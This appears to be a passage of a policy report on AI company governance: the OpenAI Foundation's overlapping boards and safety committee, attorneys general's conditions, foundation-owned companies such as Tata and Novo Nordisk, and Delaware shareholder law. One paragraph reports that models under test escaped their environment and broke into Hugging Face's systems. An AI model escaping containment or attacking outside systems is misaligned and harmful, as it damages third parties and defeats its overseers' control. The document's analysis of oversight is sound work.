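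Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, doubts that a legal duty is enough. She told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general evidently saw the risk too, because they require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, which gives the company a role in training its overseers to be independent of it.

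Completely separate boards would not remove the profit motive either. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this reward could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. A director who sat only on the Foundation's board would still know that a long delay could cost the charity billions.

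### The Safety and Security Committee

Delaware insisted that the Safety and Security Committee stay with the Foundation and not move to the company. The committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The California memorandum also requires the company to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

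The chair, currently Kolter, must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. He can attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive the information its directors regularly receive, along with any extra information they get about safety and security.

The separation rule covers only the chair. When OpenAI relaunched the committee in September 2024 with Kolter as chair, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who all now sit on the company's board. If all three are still members and only Christiano has joined, members who sit on the company's board outnumber those who don't by three to two.

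This is probably the weakest point in the agreements. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the nonprofit's directors decided how to appoint and remove committee members. If that rule still applies, the nine directors who sit on both boards could add more of themselves to the committee the week before a contested release. They would have to keep Kolter or Christiano as chair, but the other members could outvote the chair. The committee would then be much less likely to use the powers the attorneys general secured for it.

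The extent of the committee's powers before a release is also unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A power to halt releases could not have stopped this attack, because the models had not been released. The committee's approval right might have covered the tests, but the contract is not public, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security decision. Outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

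Part-time directors would need help to follow tests on this scale, and in September there was no public sign that the committee had its own staff. The Foundation could change that without the company's consent, because the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker right, because Anthropic can refuse a clearly unreasonable expense. But most of the people at the Foundation who could demand staff for the committee are also directors of the company that would have to supply them.

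### When OpenAI must notify the attorneys general

The California memorandum sets different notice periods for different changes.

| Change | Notice to California |
| --- | --- |
| Charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors | 21 days, in writing |
| Change of control of the company | 21 days, in writing |
| Change to the company's mission | 21 days, in writing |
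| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days, in writing |
| Material change to the safety committee's authority | In advance, with no set period |
| New Foundation director | None specified |
| New member of the safety committee | None specified |

The 21-day notice period begins only when the Foundation has supplied all the important facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine them. Notice gives the state time to object, but the state would still need a court to stop the change. Delaware's condition is broader and vaguer. OpenAI must give advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing half the safety committee but probably not filling a single seat.

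OpenAI therefore does not have to notify California before it chooses the people who can halt a model, although it does have to give notice before it moves its headquarters to Texas.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. He joined the Safety and Security Committee at the same time. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear its directors discuss a release and can argue with them. The published conditions guarantee observer rights only to the committee's chair, so Christiano's access seems to depend on OpenAI's continued agreement.

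Few people know more about the committee's subject. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Since leaving Anthropic's Trust, he has worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He remains a senior adviser there, and the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This removes a conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

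Christiano wrote in a post, quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), that he did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

The Foundation gave reasons for choosing him but published no selection criteria. It praised his technical judgment and his independence, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It did not name the other candidates or say who had suggested him, how the directors had voted, or whether the next director would need similar expertise. Reasons written after a choice can fit almost anyone, and in its July announcement the Foundation had praised Vélez and Vince just as warmly for quite different qualities.

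*OpenAI Report Card* suspected that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, because it came soon after the Hugging Face attack. The timing makes it likely that publicity was at least part of the motive. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen a famous scientist with milder opinions, and the motive doesn't change how useful Christiano will be on the committee.

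### Enforceable rules and the choice of people

The best argument for outside conditions is that OpenAI met this one, appointing a director by the deadline. Anthropic's Trust has had at least one empty seat since December 2023, and no outsider could set a deadline for filling it. If OpenAI had missed its deadline, California could have gone to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which handles disputes under the memorandum. OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the state's written consent.

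Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle step in if the Foundation's directors appointed company board members who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

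Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for delay is some evidence against this, though it is hard to tell how much the delays affected OpenAI.

Weissman's criticism is too sweeping, but the conditions leave the choice of people almost entirely to OpenAI. A third banker who stayed off the company's board could have filled Christiano's seat and met both states' conditions. An attorney general could not easily have objected, because no rule requires anyone on the safety committee to understand AI safety.

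Enforcement also depends on what an elected official cares about. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has been willing to act. His office opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November 2026 he sued the Foundation and the company, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

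The lawsuit provides only limited evidence about the supervision of charities. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could also use against Anthropic or any other company that he thought had endangered Californians. An attorney general would better test the 2025 conditions by challenging an appointment or asking a court to enforce the committee's powers.

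A successor might have little interest in doing either. OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) listed the company's promise to stay in the state alongside its promises on safety. An attorney general who feared losing those jobs could ignore a bad appointment, or agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general could still act alone, which is a good reason to have two supervisors, but is also elected and may face political pressure too.

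Letting an attorney general pick the directors would give a politician too much influence over an AI company. It would be safer to ask OpenAI to publish criteria for the safety committee and reserve most of the committee's seats for people who are not on the company's board. That would require at least one more Foundation-only director if the committee still has five members. The attorneys general had the most bargaining power in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object, and they may regain some of it if a stock market listing requires changes to the Foundation's Class N rights.

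## How foundation-controlled companies choose their boards

Foundations controlled large businesses long before AI companies existed. The foundation behind the Danish brewer Carlsberg, for example, dates from 1876. The people who cast the controlling votes in such companies do not personally own the shares, and they usually choose their own successors. Both are also true of Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors, so the older companies give some idea of what happens when such people disagree.

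### Denmark, Germany, India and the United States

Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that run or own businesses, including several of the country's biggest companies. A founder typically gives the foundation shares with extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes at the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 28% of the capital. The foundation spends its dividends on research and charity.

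A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the shares in Bosch, the German engineering company, but has no votes. A partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital, and its partners choose new partners. This structure is close to the design of Anthropic's Class T share, except that former Bosch executives have been among the partners. At Zeiss, the German optics company, the science ministers of two states sit on the body that administers the controlling foundation, so an election can change who holds those seats.

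In India, charities founded by members of the Tata family hold 66% of Tata Sons, the parent of a group that makes cars, steel and software. Foundation control is rare in the United States because tax law since 1969 has generally stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes. The limit does not apply to schools, so a trust for a school in Pennsylvania can control the chocolate maker Hershey.

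| Controlling body | Who chooses its members | Public supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsberg Foundation | A learned academy | Danish Business Authority |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Its own board, with some seats for employees | Danish Business Authority |
| Tata trusts | The sitting trustees | Charity Commissioner of Maharashtra |
| Hershey Trust Company | The sitting directors, in practice | Attorney General of Pennsylvania |

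### Carlsberg's academy

The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, a learned society, elects all five members of the Carlsberg Foundation's board from among its own members. Only academy members with ties to Denmark or Danish research can vote or stand for election, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters*. Three seats go to natural scientists and two to scholars in the humanities and social sciences, according to the foundation's *Board of directors* (2025).

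The Carlsberg Foundation's (2025) rules of procedure for its board set five-year terms, with one member standing down each year. Members can win re-election but must retire by the end of the financial year in which they turn 70. If someone leaves early, the successor serves only the rest of that term, so the terms stay staggered. Unless members resign early, a faction in the academy would need three years of elections to take over the board. At Anthropic, where trustees serve one-year terms, a majority could change the Trust much faster.

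Academy members elect new members, so this chain of appointments also ends in a group that chooses itself. But the academy has hundreds of members, who elect colleagues for their scholarship and not for their views on the brewing business. A chief executive who wanted a friendlier board would have to persuade many of its members.

The professors have some stake in Carlsberg's profits, though. The foundation's grants for basic research in Denmark depend on those profits, and some of the professors who elect its board will also apply for those grants. A scientific academy that chose trustees for an AI company would have the same conflict of interest if the company funded its members' laboratories.

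Restricting the board to academy members also rules out most people who have run a business or a government department. The foundation partly makes up for this by electing academics who study business, such as Majken Schultz, a professor of management who is also deputy chair of Carlsberg's own board. Her page on the foundation's website, *Majken Schultz*, lists her election date, the end of her term, her other posts and her 400 Carlsberg shares. It also classes her as independent, which shows that a Danish foundation can apply that word to someone who helps lead the company it controls.

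For decades after Carlsberg listed its shares in 1970, all five of its foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. The Carlsberg Foundation (2021) announced what it called a historic change, under which fewer of them would sit on both boards. OpenAI adopted the same custom of overlapping boards almost from the start of its new structure.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

By 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the obesity drug market, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. The company's board and its controlling foundation agreed that the board needed new members but disagreed on how many. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) reported that the board wanted to add a few new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration".

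On 21 October, chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors announced that they would not stand for re-election. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed replacements the same day. It nominated Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and was a former chief executive of the company, as chair. Shareholders elected him on 14 November, along with a new vice chair and two other directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

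The foundation had enough votes to win alone, since all other investors together held only about 23%. Some minority investors, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, declined to support Sørensen, and critics disliked one man chairing both the company and its controlling shareholder.

The new board was also smaller. One of the foundation's candidates, Mikael Dolsten, had dropped out, and Novo Nordisk (2025) told shareholders that the foundation would not replace him at that meeting. The incoming board would look for two more candidates itself, in time for a vote in March 2026. Until then, the company had five directors elected by shareholders, down from eight, so the four elected by employees made up almost half of the board, up from a third.

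Investors could complain that the foundation had been heavy-handed, but nobody seriously disputed that the new directors held their seats, because the rule was simple and the foundation plainly had the votes. The public dispute lasted 24 days from the announcement to the election, which is quick for a company of this size but too slow to stop a model due for release in a week. The OpenAI Foundation could presumably move faster, because it appoints directors itself without having to win a vote at a shareholders' meeting.

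The foundation replaced the board because the business was doing badly. The case shows that a foundation will replace a board to protect the company's commercial position, but it provides much less evidence about whether one would do so if it harmed that position.

### Two out of two at Tata

Ratan Tata chaired the Tata trusts until he died in October 2024, and the trustees usually decided by consensus. His half-brother Noel Tata succeeded him. That same month, the trustees adopted a protocol for nominee directors, whom the trusts place on the board of Tata Sons. According to Business Standard's *Tata row* (2026), nominee directors had to vote as the trustees advised, and the trusts could withdraw anyone who did not.

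The consensus lasted less than a year. In September 2025 the trustees split over whether to keep Vijay Singh as one of their three nominees on the Tata Sons board. He then left the board but remained a trustee. The next month Noel Tata, Singh and Venu Srinivasan voted against renewing the term of a fellow trustee, Mehli Mistry, who lost his seat. Mistry's supporters argued that the trustees had already agreed to renew one another's terms without limit. Mistry later took the matter to the Maharashtra Charity Commissioner, who supervises charities in the state, and alleged conflicts of interest and governance lapses, according to Free Press Journal's *Mehli Mistry Challenges Non-Renewal Of Tata Trusts Tenure, Alleges Governance Lapses*.

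A majority of Anthropic's trustees could drop a colleague the way Tata's trustees did. The removal did not even unite the group at Tata, where Srinivasan and Singh had turned against Noel Tata within a year.

In September 2025 Maharashtra changed its law so that lifetime trustees could fill no more than a quarter of a charity's seats. The Charity Commissioner, the public supervisor, later froze the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, one of the two main Tata trusts, over an alleged breach of the rules on lifetime trustees. Its trustees could not meet, and grants worth about 4 billion rupees awaited their approval in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Sir Ratan Tata Trust Seeks Relief From Restrictions* (2026).

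The freeze also affected Tata Sons, whose articles of association (its basic rules) require the two main trusts to name a joint representative to attend shareholders' meetings. With one trust frozen, there was no representative, so Tata Sons could not hold its annual meeting in August. This delayed a vote on whether its chairman, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, should remain a director. The Commissioner was trying to enforce a sensible limit on lifetime seats, but one result was that the majority owners could not vote.

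On 17 September 2026 the board of Tata Sons voted on giving Chandrasekaran another five years as chairman. He abstained, and the other directors backed him by four votes to one. The company's articles also require the support of a majority of the trusts' nominee directors. Only two were left, and Srinivasan was in favour while Noel Tata was against. Harish Manwani, who was chairing that part of the meeting, used a casting vote to break the tie.

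The trusts called the result invalid, saying in a statement that "Majority amongst two is two and not one," as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tata Trusts challenges Chandrasekaran's reappointment* (2026). Tata Sons replied that a majority cannot mean everyone and that its articles allow the chairman to settle such a split. Both arguments, which appear in Business Standard's *Maharashtra Public Trusts Act enters Tata Trusts versus Tata Sons battle* (2026), are plausible.

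The question would not have come up with three nominee directors, since two out of three is a majority. Singh's departure made the rule ambiguous a year before anyone needed to rely on it, much as Jay Kreps's resignation left Anthropic's board evenly divided.

The trusts had also tried to control Srinivasan's vote directly. The day before the meeting, the other main trust, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, sent him a resolution meant to keep him out of the discussion, and he ignored it. Rohinton Nariman, a former Supreme Court judge, had advised the trusts in 2025 that their protocol was "contrary to the law", because directors must use their own judgement. Similarly, an AI company's trustees can elect a director who seems likely to delay a dangerous model, but they may not be able to order that director to vote for the delay.

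In November the trustees of the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust voted three to two to sue. The Pioneer's *Tata Trusts move Bombay High Court to challenge Chairman's reappointment* (2026) listed Noel Tata, his son Neville and Bhaskar Bhat in favour, and Srinivasan and Singh against. Neville Tata and Bhat, two of the three who voted to sue, had become trustees only after Mistry lost his seat.

*Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (Malik, 2026) reports that Srinivasan had already asked the Charity Commissioner to investigate how Noel and Neville Tata became trustees. If Neville's appointment were invalid, the vote to sue would be a two-two tie, so the trustees have to defend an old appointment before they can be sure their new decision stands. Opponents of a safety intervention could put an AI company's overseers in the same position.

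On 27 November the Bombay High Court refused to stop the next board meeting but said that any decisions made there would depend on the outcome of the case (Joshi, 2026, *No relief for Tata Trusts*). Three days later the board approved a plan to list Tata Sons on the stock market, over Noel Tata's dissent. Rediff's *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan* (2026) reported that Chandrasekaran used his casting vote. The court will next hear the case on 21 January 2027. Lawyers were examining whether the trusts had needed the Charity Commissioner's consent to sue, which can take six months to obtain.

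In January, a court can still undo the plan for a listing, because the listing will probably not have happened by then. It could not undo the release of an AI model that customers had been using since November, especially if people could download it. This kind of delay therefore helps a company that wants to release a model more than it helps Tata Sons.

In June 2026 Singh asked the Charity Commissioner to look into a 1989 transfer of Tata Sons shares. The Commissioner closed the complaint and criticised Singh for hiding it from his colleagues, calling his conduct "unbecoming of a Trustee", The Pioneer's *Tata Trusts* (2026) reported. The Commissioner can also suspend or remove trustees for breach of trust. The criticism may have been fair, but a trustee with a real concern might now hesitate to raise it privately with the Commissioner. A trustee at an AI company might likewise hesitate to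 tell a supervisor that colleagues seemed to be hiding a dangerous test result.

### Hershey and the attorney general

Milton Hershey left his chocolate company to a school for orphans. The Hershey Trust Company manages the school's fortune and has roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate company. The school's trust owns the Hershey Trust Company, so in practice the trust company's directors elect themselves.

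In 2002 the directors decided to sell the chocolate company because more than half of the school's money was in a single stock. But residents of Hershey feared job losses, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court. A judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the directors then rejected an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Most of the 17 directors soon left the board under pressure from Fisher.

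The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied Hershey's share price during these weeks and estimated that abandoning the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including more than $800 million for the school's trust. By their estimate, Fisher, the official responsible for protecting the charity, made it considerably poorer. Others would say that he protected the town, which Milton Hershey had built and also cared about.

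After complaints about directors' pay and conflicts of interest, a later attorney general's office reached a settlement in 2016 that required several long-serving directors to leave and limited future directors to ten years. This is closer to the kind of supervision an AI company's overseers might need, because it changed the rules for holding a seat and left the choice of people to the board. But it came 14 years after the failed sale, and many of the complaints were old by then.

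The Hershey case illustrates what a politically ambitious attorney general might do at OpenAI. Attorney General Fisher intervened within weeks and changed who sat on the board. But he acted to protect jobs in one town, and delaying a model would be more likely to threaten jobs than to save them.

### Danish supervision

In Denmark, a government agency called the Danish Business Authority supervises commercial foundations under a 2014 law, the Commercial Foundations Act. It can dismiss a board member for serious misconduct. A foundation needs the agency's consent to change its charter, so the board cannot change the charter's rules for choosing members on its own. The founder and close relatives also need consent to form a majority of the board.

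An official committee also issues recommendations, and a foundation must either follow each one or explain publicly why it does not ("comply or explain"). Carlsberg's foundation, for example, has to explain its five-year terms because the recommended maximum is four years. Several recommendations cover matters that are unsettled at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Danish recommendation | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
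| --- | --- | --- |
| A structured and transparent way to recruit members | Very probably public rules since October 2026, but a private search | No published criteria |
| Terms of two to four years | One year | One year under the 2016 bylaws |
| Most members stay off the company's board | No trustee is a director | Nine of 11 sit on both boards |

The recommended minimum term of two years would give Anthropic's trustees some protection from one another. But the Danish approach would not force OpenAI to separate its boards. The Foundation could explain the overlap instead, as it already does, and the rules do not require the explanation to be convincing.

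The main benefit of comply or explain is that outsiders get the same facts about every foundation each year. They can see when each member joined, when their term ends and what other posts they hold, as on Schultz's page. If Anthropic's Trust had published these facts, outsiders would not have had to piece together its membership from announcements and news reports.

### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

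In the 1990s, Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, found that the foundation-owned companies among Denmark's 300 largest did about as well as the others. In a 2004 article subtitled *Do Companies Need Owners?*, he and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange also did no worse than the rest. These results surprised many economists, who had expected managers to grow lazy without owners who stood to gain from watching them.

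Supporters of foundation ownership often cite the Danish research finding that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. In 2018 Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn also reported that foundation-owned companies borrow less, keep the same owners for longer and replace their managers less often.

Much of the gap in survival may come from which companies end up with a foundation. Founders usually transfer a company to a foundation late in life, when the company is already large and profitable and has outlived most of its early rivals. Researchers can compare companies of similar age and size, but they cannot easily measure whether founders who planned for the very long term also ran better companies.

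Even if foundation ownership helps companies survive, that isn't clearly good for AI safety. A company can last for a century because its overseers are careful, or because they never risk its income. Replacing managers less often might likewise reflect patience with good managers or reluctance to confront bad ones.

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen came closer to asking who should sit on the board. Using data from 2003 to 2008, they measured the "managerial distance" between 113 Danish companies and the foundations that owned them. Distance was greater when, for example, different people sat on the two boards. Companies with more distance tended to be more profitable. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that foundation directors who are not involved in running a company judge it more like an owner would.

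This result is modest evidence against OpenAI's claim that overlapping boards work better. Profit is not the most important outcome for an oversight body at an AI company. A foundation might also have kept its distance because its company was already doing well and needed little attention.

No study appears to isolate the effect of appointment rules. Researchers would have to compare foundations whose members choose their own successors with similar foundations where an academy, a court or employees choose the members. Few large companies are controlled by foundations of the second kind, and each founder chose the rule for reasons that probably affected the company in other ways too. Maharashtra's limit on lifetime trustees might offer a better test, because it forced many charities to change their boards at about the same time, regardless of how well they were doing. But few of those charities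 control a company.

### How far the comparison goes

None of these foundations is known for keeping a product off the market because it was dangerous. Brewers rarely face that decision. Drug makers face it regularly, but regulators must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, so Novo Nordisk's foundation does not have to be the last check. An AI company's overseers may have to make the decision themselves, with less evidence and less time.

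The foundations also seldom have to choose between their mission and the company's income. When Carlsberg sells more beer, its foundation can pay for more research. The OpenAI Foundation benefits in a similar way, since a higher share price gives it more to spend on charity, but it is also supposed to be willing to halt a profitable model. We cannot learn from the older foundations' record how people behave when these two duties conflict.

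Most of the older foundations have had decades to work out their customs, and their founders are usually dead. Anthropic's Trust is three years old, and the founders it helps oversee still run the company. These founders and the trustees helped choose one another, and they would have few precedents for settling a disagreement.

Even old foundations can have gaps in their rules. The main Tata trusts are around a century old, and their trustees ended up in court two years after Ratan Tata died. While he was in charge, his authority settled questions that the written rules left open, such as how many of two nominee directors make a majority. At Anthropic, good relations between the founders and the trustees may serve the same purpose today. The best time to find gaps in the rules is while those relations are still good, because the two sides will agree more easily on a definition before either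 knows which one it needs.

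## Shareholder challenges to boards that shareholders do not elect

Some minority investors in Novo Nordisk withheld support from the foundation's chosen chair, but he took office anyway. Shareholders of Anthropic or OpenAI would have as little chance of outvoting the bodies that appoint most or all of the directors. They could still sue, but most of the suits open to them would not reduce the appointing body's powers.

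### What a shareholder can attack

Suppose the directors elected by Anthropic's Trust delay a model for six months and the share price falls by a third. An angry shareholder has several possible targets.

| Target | A possible argument | What happens if the shareholder wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The arrangement | The Trust has no lawful right to elect directors | The Trust loses its appointing power |
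| One appointment | The trustees broke their own rules when they elected a director | The seat falls vacant and the Trust fills it again |
| The decision | The directors delayed the model without looking at the evidence | The court may block the delay, and the Trust keeps its power |
| A director's conduct | A director secretly worked for a competitor that gained from the delay | The director pays damages or leaves, and the Trust chooses a successor |

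Only a challenge to the whole arrangement would take away the Trust's power, but a challenge to one appointment is easier to start. Any stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to decide whether a director validly holds a seat. The case could also involve whether the trustees were validly appointed. If three trustees elected a director by two votes to one, and one of the two who voted in favour had joined the Trust improperly, the director's seat would be in doubt.

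A shareholder might also sue the trustees. The trust agreement lets large, long-standing stockholders enforce it. Delaware law also places duties on controlling stockholders. Since 2025, the statutory definition has included anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board, which seems to cover Anthropic's Trust.

In 2024 the Court of Chancery considered how far those duties limit the removal of directors. Edward Lampert controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, whose directors planned to liquidate its main business. He removed two of them and changed the bylaws to make liquidation harder. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster held that a controlling stockholder who uses votes in this way must not harm the company or its other investors, either knowingly or through gross negligence. He decided that Lampert had met this standard, because Lampert sincerely believed the liquidation would destroy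 value and had good reasons to think so. (Lampert lost a separate claim about the price he later paid to buy out the other investors.)

Trustees who removed directors to stop a profitable release would have a harder case to defend than Lampert did, because they would expect the delay to cost investors money. But they could point to Anthropic's public purpose, which Sears Hometown lacked. The 2025 law also ended damages claims against controlling stockholders for carelessness alone.

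### The founder's contract at Moelis

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company and took it public in 2014. Under a contract he signed with the company at the time, the board needed his approval for almost anything it did, he controlled who sat on its committees, and he could in effect choose most of the directors, according to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026) reports that he also held 96.8% of the votes. Those votes alone would have let him elect the whole board, but they would not have let him approve the board's decisions in advance.

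A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, bought shares in Moelis & Company in November 2014 and sued the company in March 2023. Under Delaware law, the board manages a company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, but Moelis's rights were in a contract. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), the judge from the Sears Hometown case struck down Moelis's approval rights and control over committees.

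His ruling on board seats was more mixed. He upheld Moelis's right to name candidates and the company's promise to put them forward for election. But he ruled that the company could not bind its directors to recommend those candidates to shareholders, fill vacancies with Moelis's choices or keep the board at an agreed size, because those were decisions for the directors to make when the time came.

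Many founders and private equity firms had similar contracts. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the decision cast doubt on thousands of them. Within months, Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 313, which allows a company to make this kind of contract with its stockholders. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the new law did not apply to cases already in court, so Moelis still had to appeal.

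The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026 without deciding whether the contract was valid. The appeal depended on whether the contract was void or voidable. An act is void if the company had no power to perform it, and the passage of time cannot make it valid. If the company had the power but used it in the wrong way, the act is voidable, and a challenger who waits too long loses the right to complain. According to *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026), the court's test is whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result.

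Moelis & Company could lawfully have written the same rights into its charter, so the contract was only voidable. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, report that the fund sued nine years after the company disclosed the contract and six years after the comparable time limit had run out. The fund argued that the contract was a continuing wrong, so the time limit kept restarting. The court disagreed because the company had signed the contract on one date and everything since was an effect of that. The law firm Cooley (2026) expects the decision to make such challenges harder in practice.

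### Why a right in the charter is safer

Even the 2024 ruling against Moelis would have done little to weaken Anthropic's Trust. Laster wrote that "when restricting the board's authority, the tailoring must take place in the charter" (quoted in Troutman Pepper, 2024), and suggested that a company could issue a "golden share" carrying the right to appoint directors. *Chancery Rejects Validity of "New Wave" Stockholder Agreement Terms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that this would work because the terms of such a share are part of the charter. The objection to Moelis's contract therefore does not apply unless those terms break a rule that no charter can change.

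Anthropic's Class T share and the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock closely resemble golden shares. Delaware's statute expressly lets a charter give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. A shareholder who claimed that the Trust could not lawfully elect four of Anthropic's seven directors would very probably lose.

Side agreements are slightly easier to challenge. Early in 2024, a shareholder might have challenged a contract that bound Anthropic's board to consult the Trust or pay for its advisers. But Senate Bill 313 now permits many such promises to a shareholder, and the Trust is a shareholder. The old voting agreement would also be hard to challenge, because Delaware law expressly authorises agreements among shareholders about how they will vote, as Troutman Pepper notes.

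### eBay and the culture of Craigslist

A lawfully appointed board can still break the law in what it decides. The best-known Delaware case about directors who put a mission ahead of profit is *eBay v. Newmark* (Court of Chancery, 2010).

Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, and together owned about 72% of it. eBay had bought the other 28.4% in 2004. The voting rules at the time let shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate, so anyone with more than a quarter of the votes could always fill one of the three board seats. eBay also had a veto over certain changes, which it would lose if it began to compete with Craigslist. In 2007, eBay launched a rival site, Kijiji, in the United States.

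Newmark and Buckmaster responded by staggering the directors' terms, so that shareholders elected only one director a year and the majority would win every seat. They also adopted a poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy new stock at a discount if someone acquires too large a stake. Finally, they offered shareholders one new share for every five they held if they gave Craigslist the first chance to buy their stock. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted the offer and eBay refused it, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9%, just below the 25% it needed to be sure of a seat.

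The two men defended the poison pill as a way to protect Craigslist's culture of public service, especially after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler found that they had made no serious attempt to prove that this culture benefited stockholders. He admired what they had built, but they had chosen to run it as a for-profit corporation and had taken eBay's money. He wrote that the "'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least" that directors have a duty to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

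Chandler cancelled the poison pill and the new shares. He let Newmark and Buckmaster keep the staggered terms because Delaware law allows them and eBay had given up its veto by launching Kijiji. eBay recovered its full stake but could no longer elect a director. Newmark and Buckmaster kept control over who sat on the board, even though their defence of the mission failed in court.

### What public benefit corporation law changes

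Newmark and Buckmaster would have had a better argument if they had run Craigslist as a public benefit corporation, a form Delaware did not create until 2013. Under *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code, a director meets the duty to balance profit against the company's wider obligations if the decision is "both informed and disinterested" and at least one person of sound judgment could approve of it.

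That standard is easy for directors to meet. If Anthropic's directors read the test results, had no personal stake in the outcome and delayed a model because it had helped testers design a pathogen, a shareholder could hardly show that no sensible person would agree. The shareholder would have a stronger case if the directors had delayed the model after a five-minute discussion without reading anything.

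The statute also limits the damages a winning shareholder could collect. A director's failure to balance these interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock is not enough by itself to create a conflict in these cases. Most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for anything short of disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder might persuade a court to stop a decision but collect nothing from the directors who made it.

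This protection would also apply if a shareholder sued because they thought Anthropic was releasing models too quickly. The shareholder would have to show that the directors had failed to meet the same low standard. People who own no stock could not sue under the statute, because the directors do not owe their balancing duty to the public.

It probably would not have saved all three of Craigslist's measures either. A plaintiff could argue that a poison pill serves to keep the current managers in control and has little to do with balancing anyone's interests. Delaware courts look more closely at such decisions.

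### Who can sue over the balance

Stockholders who want to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, 2% is worth far more than $2 million.

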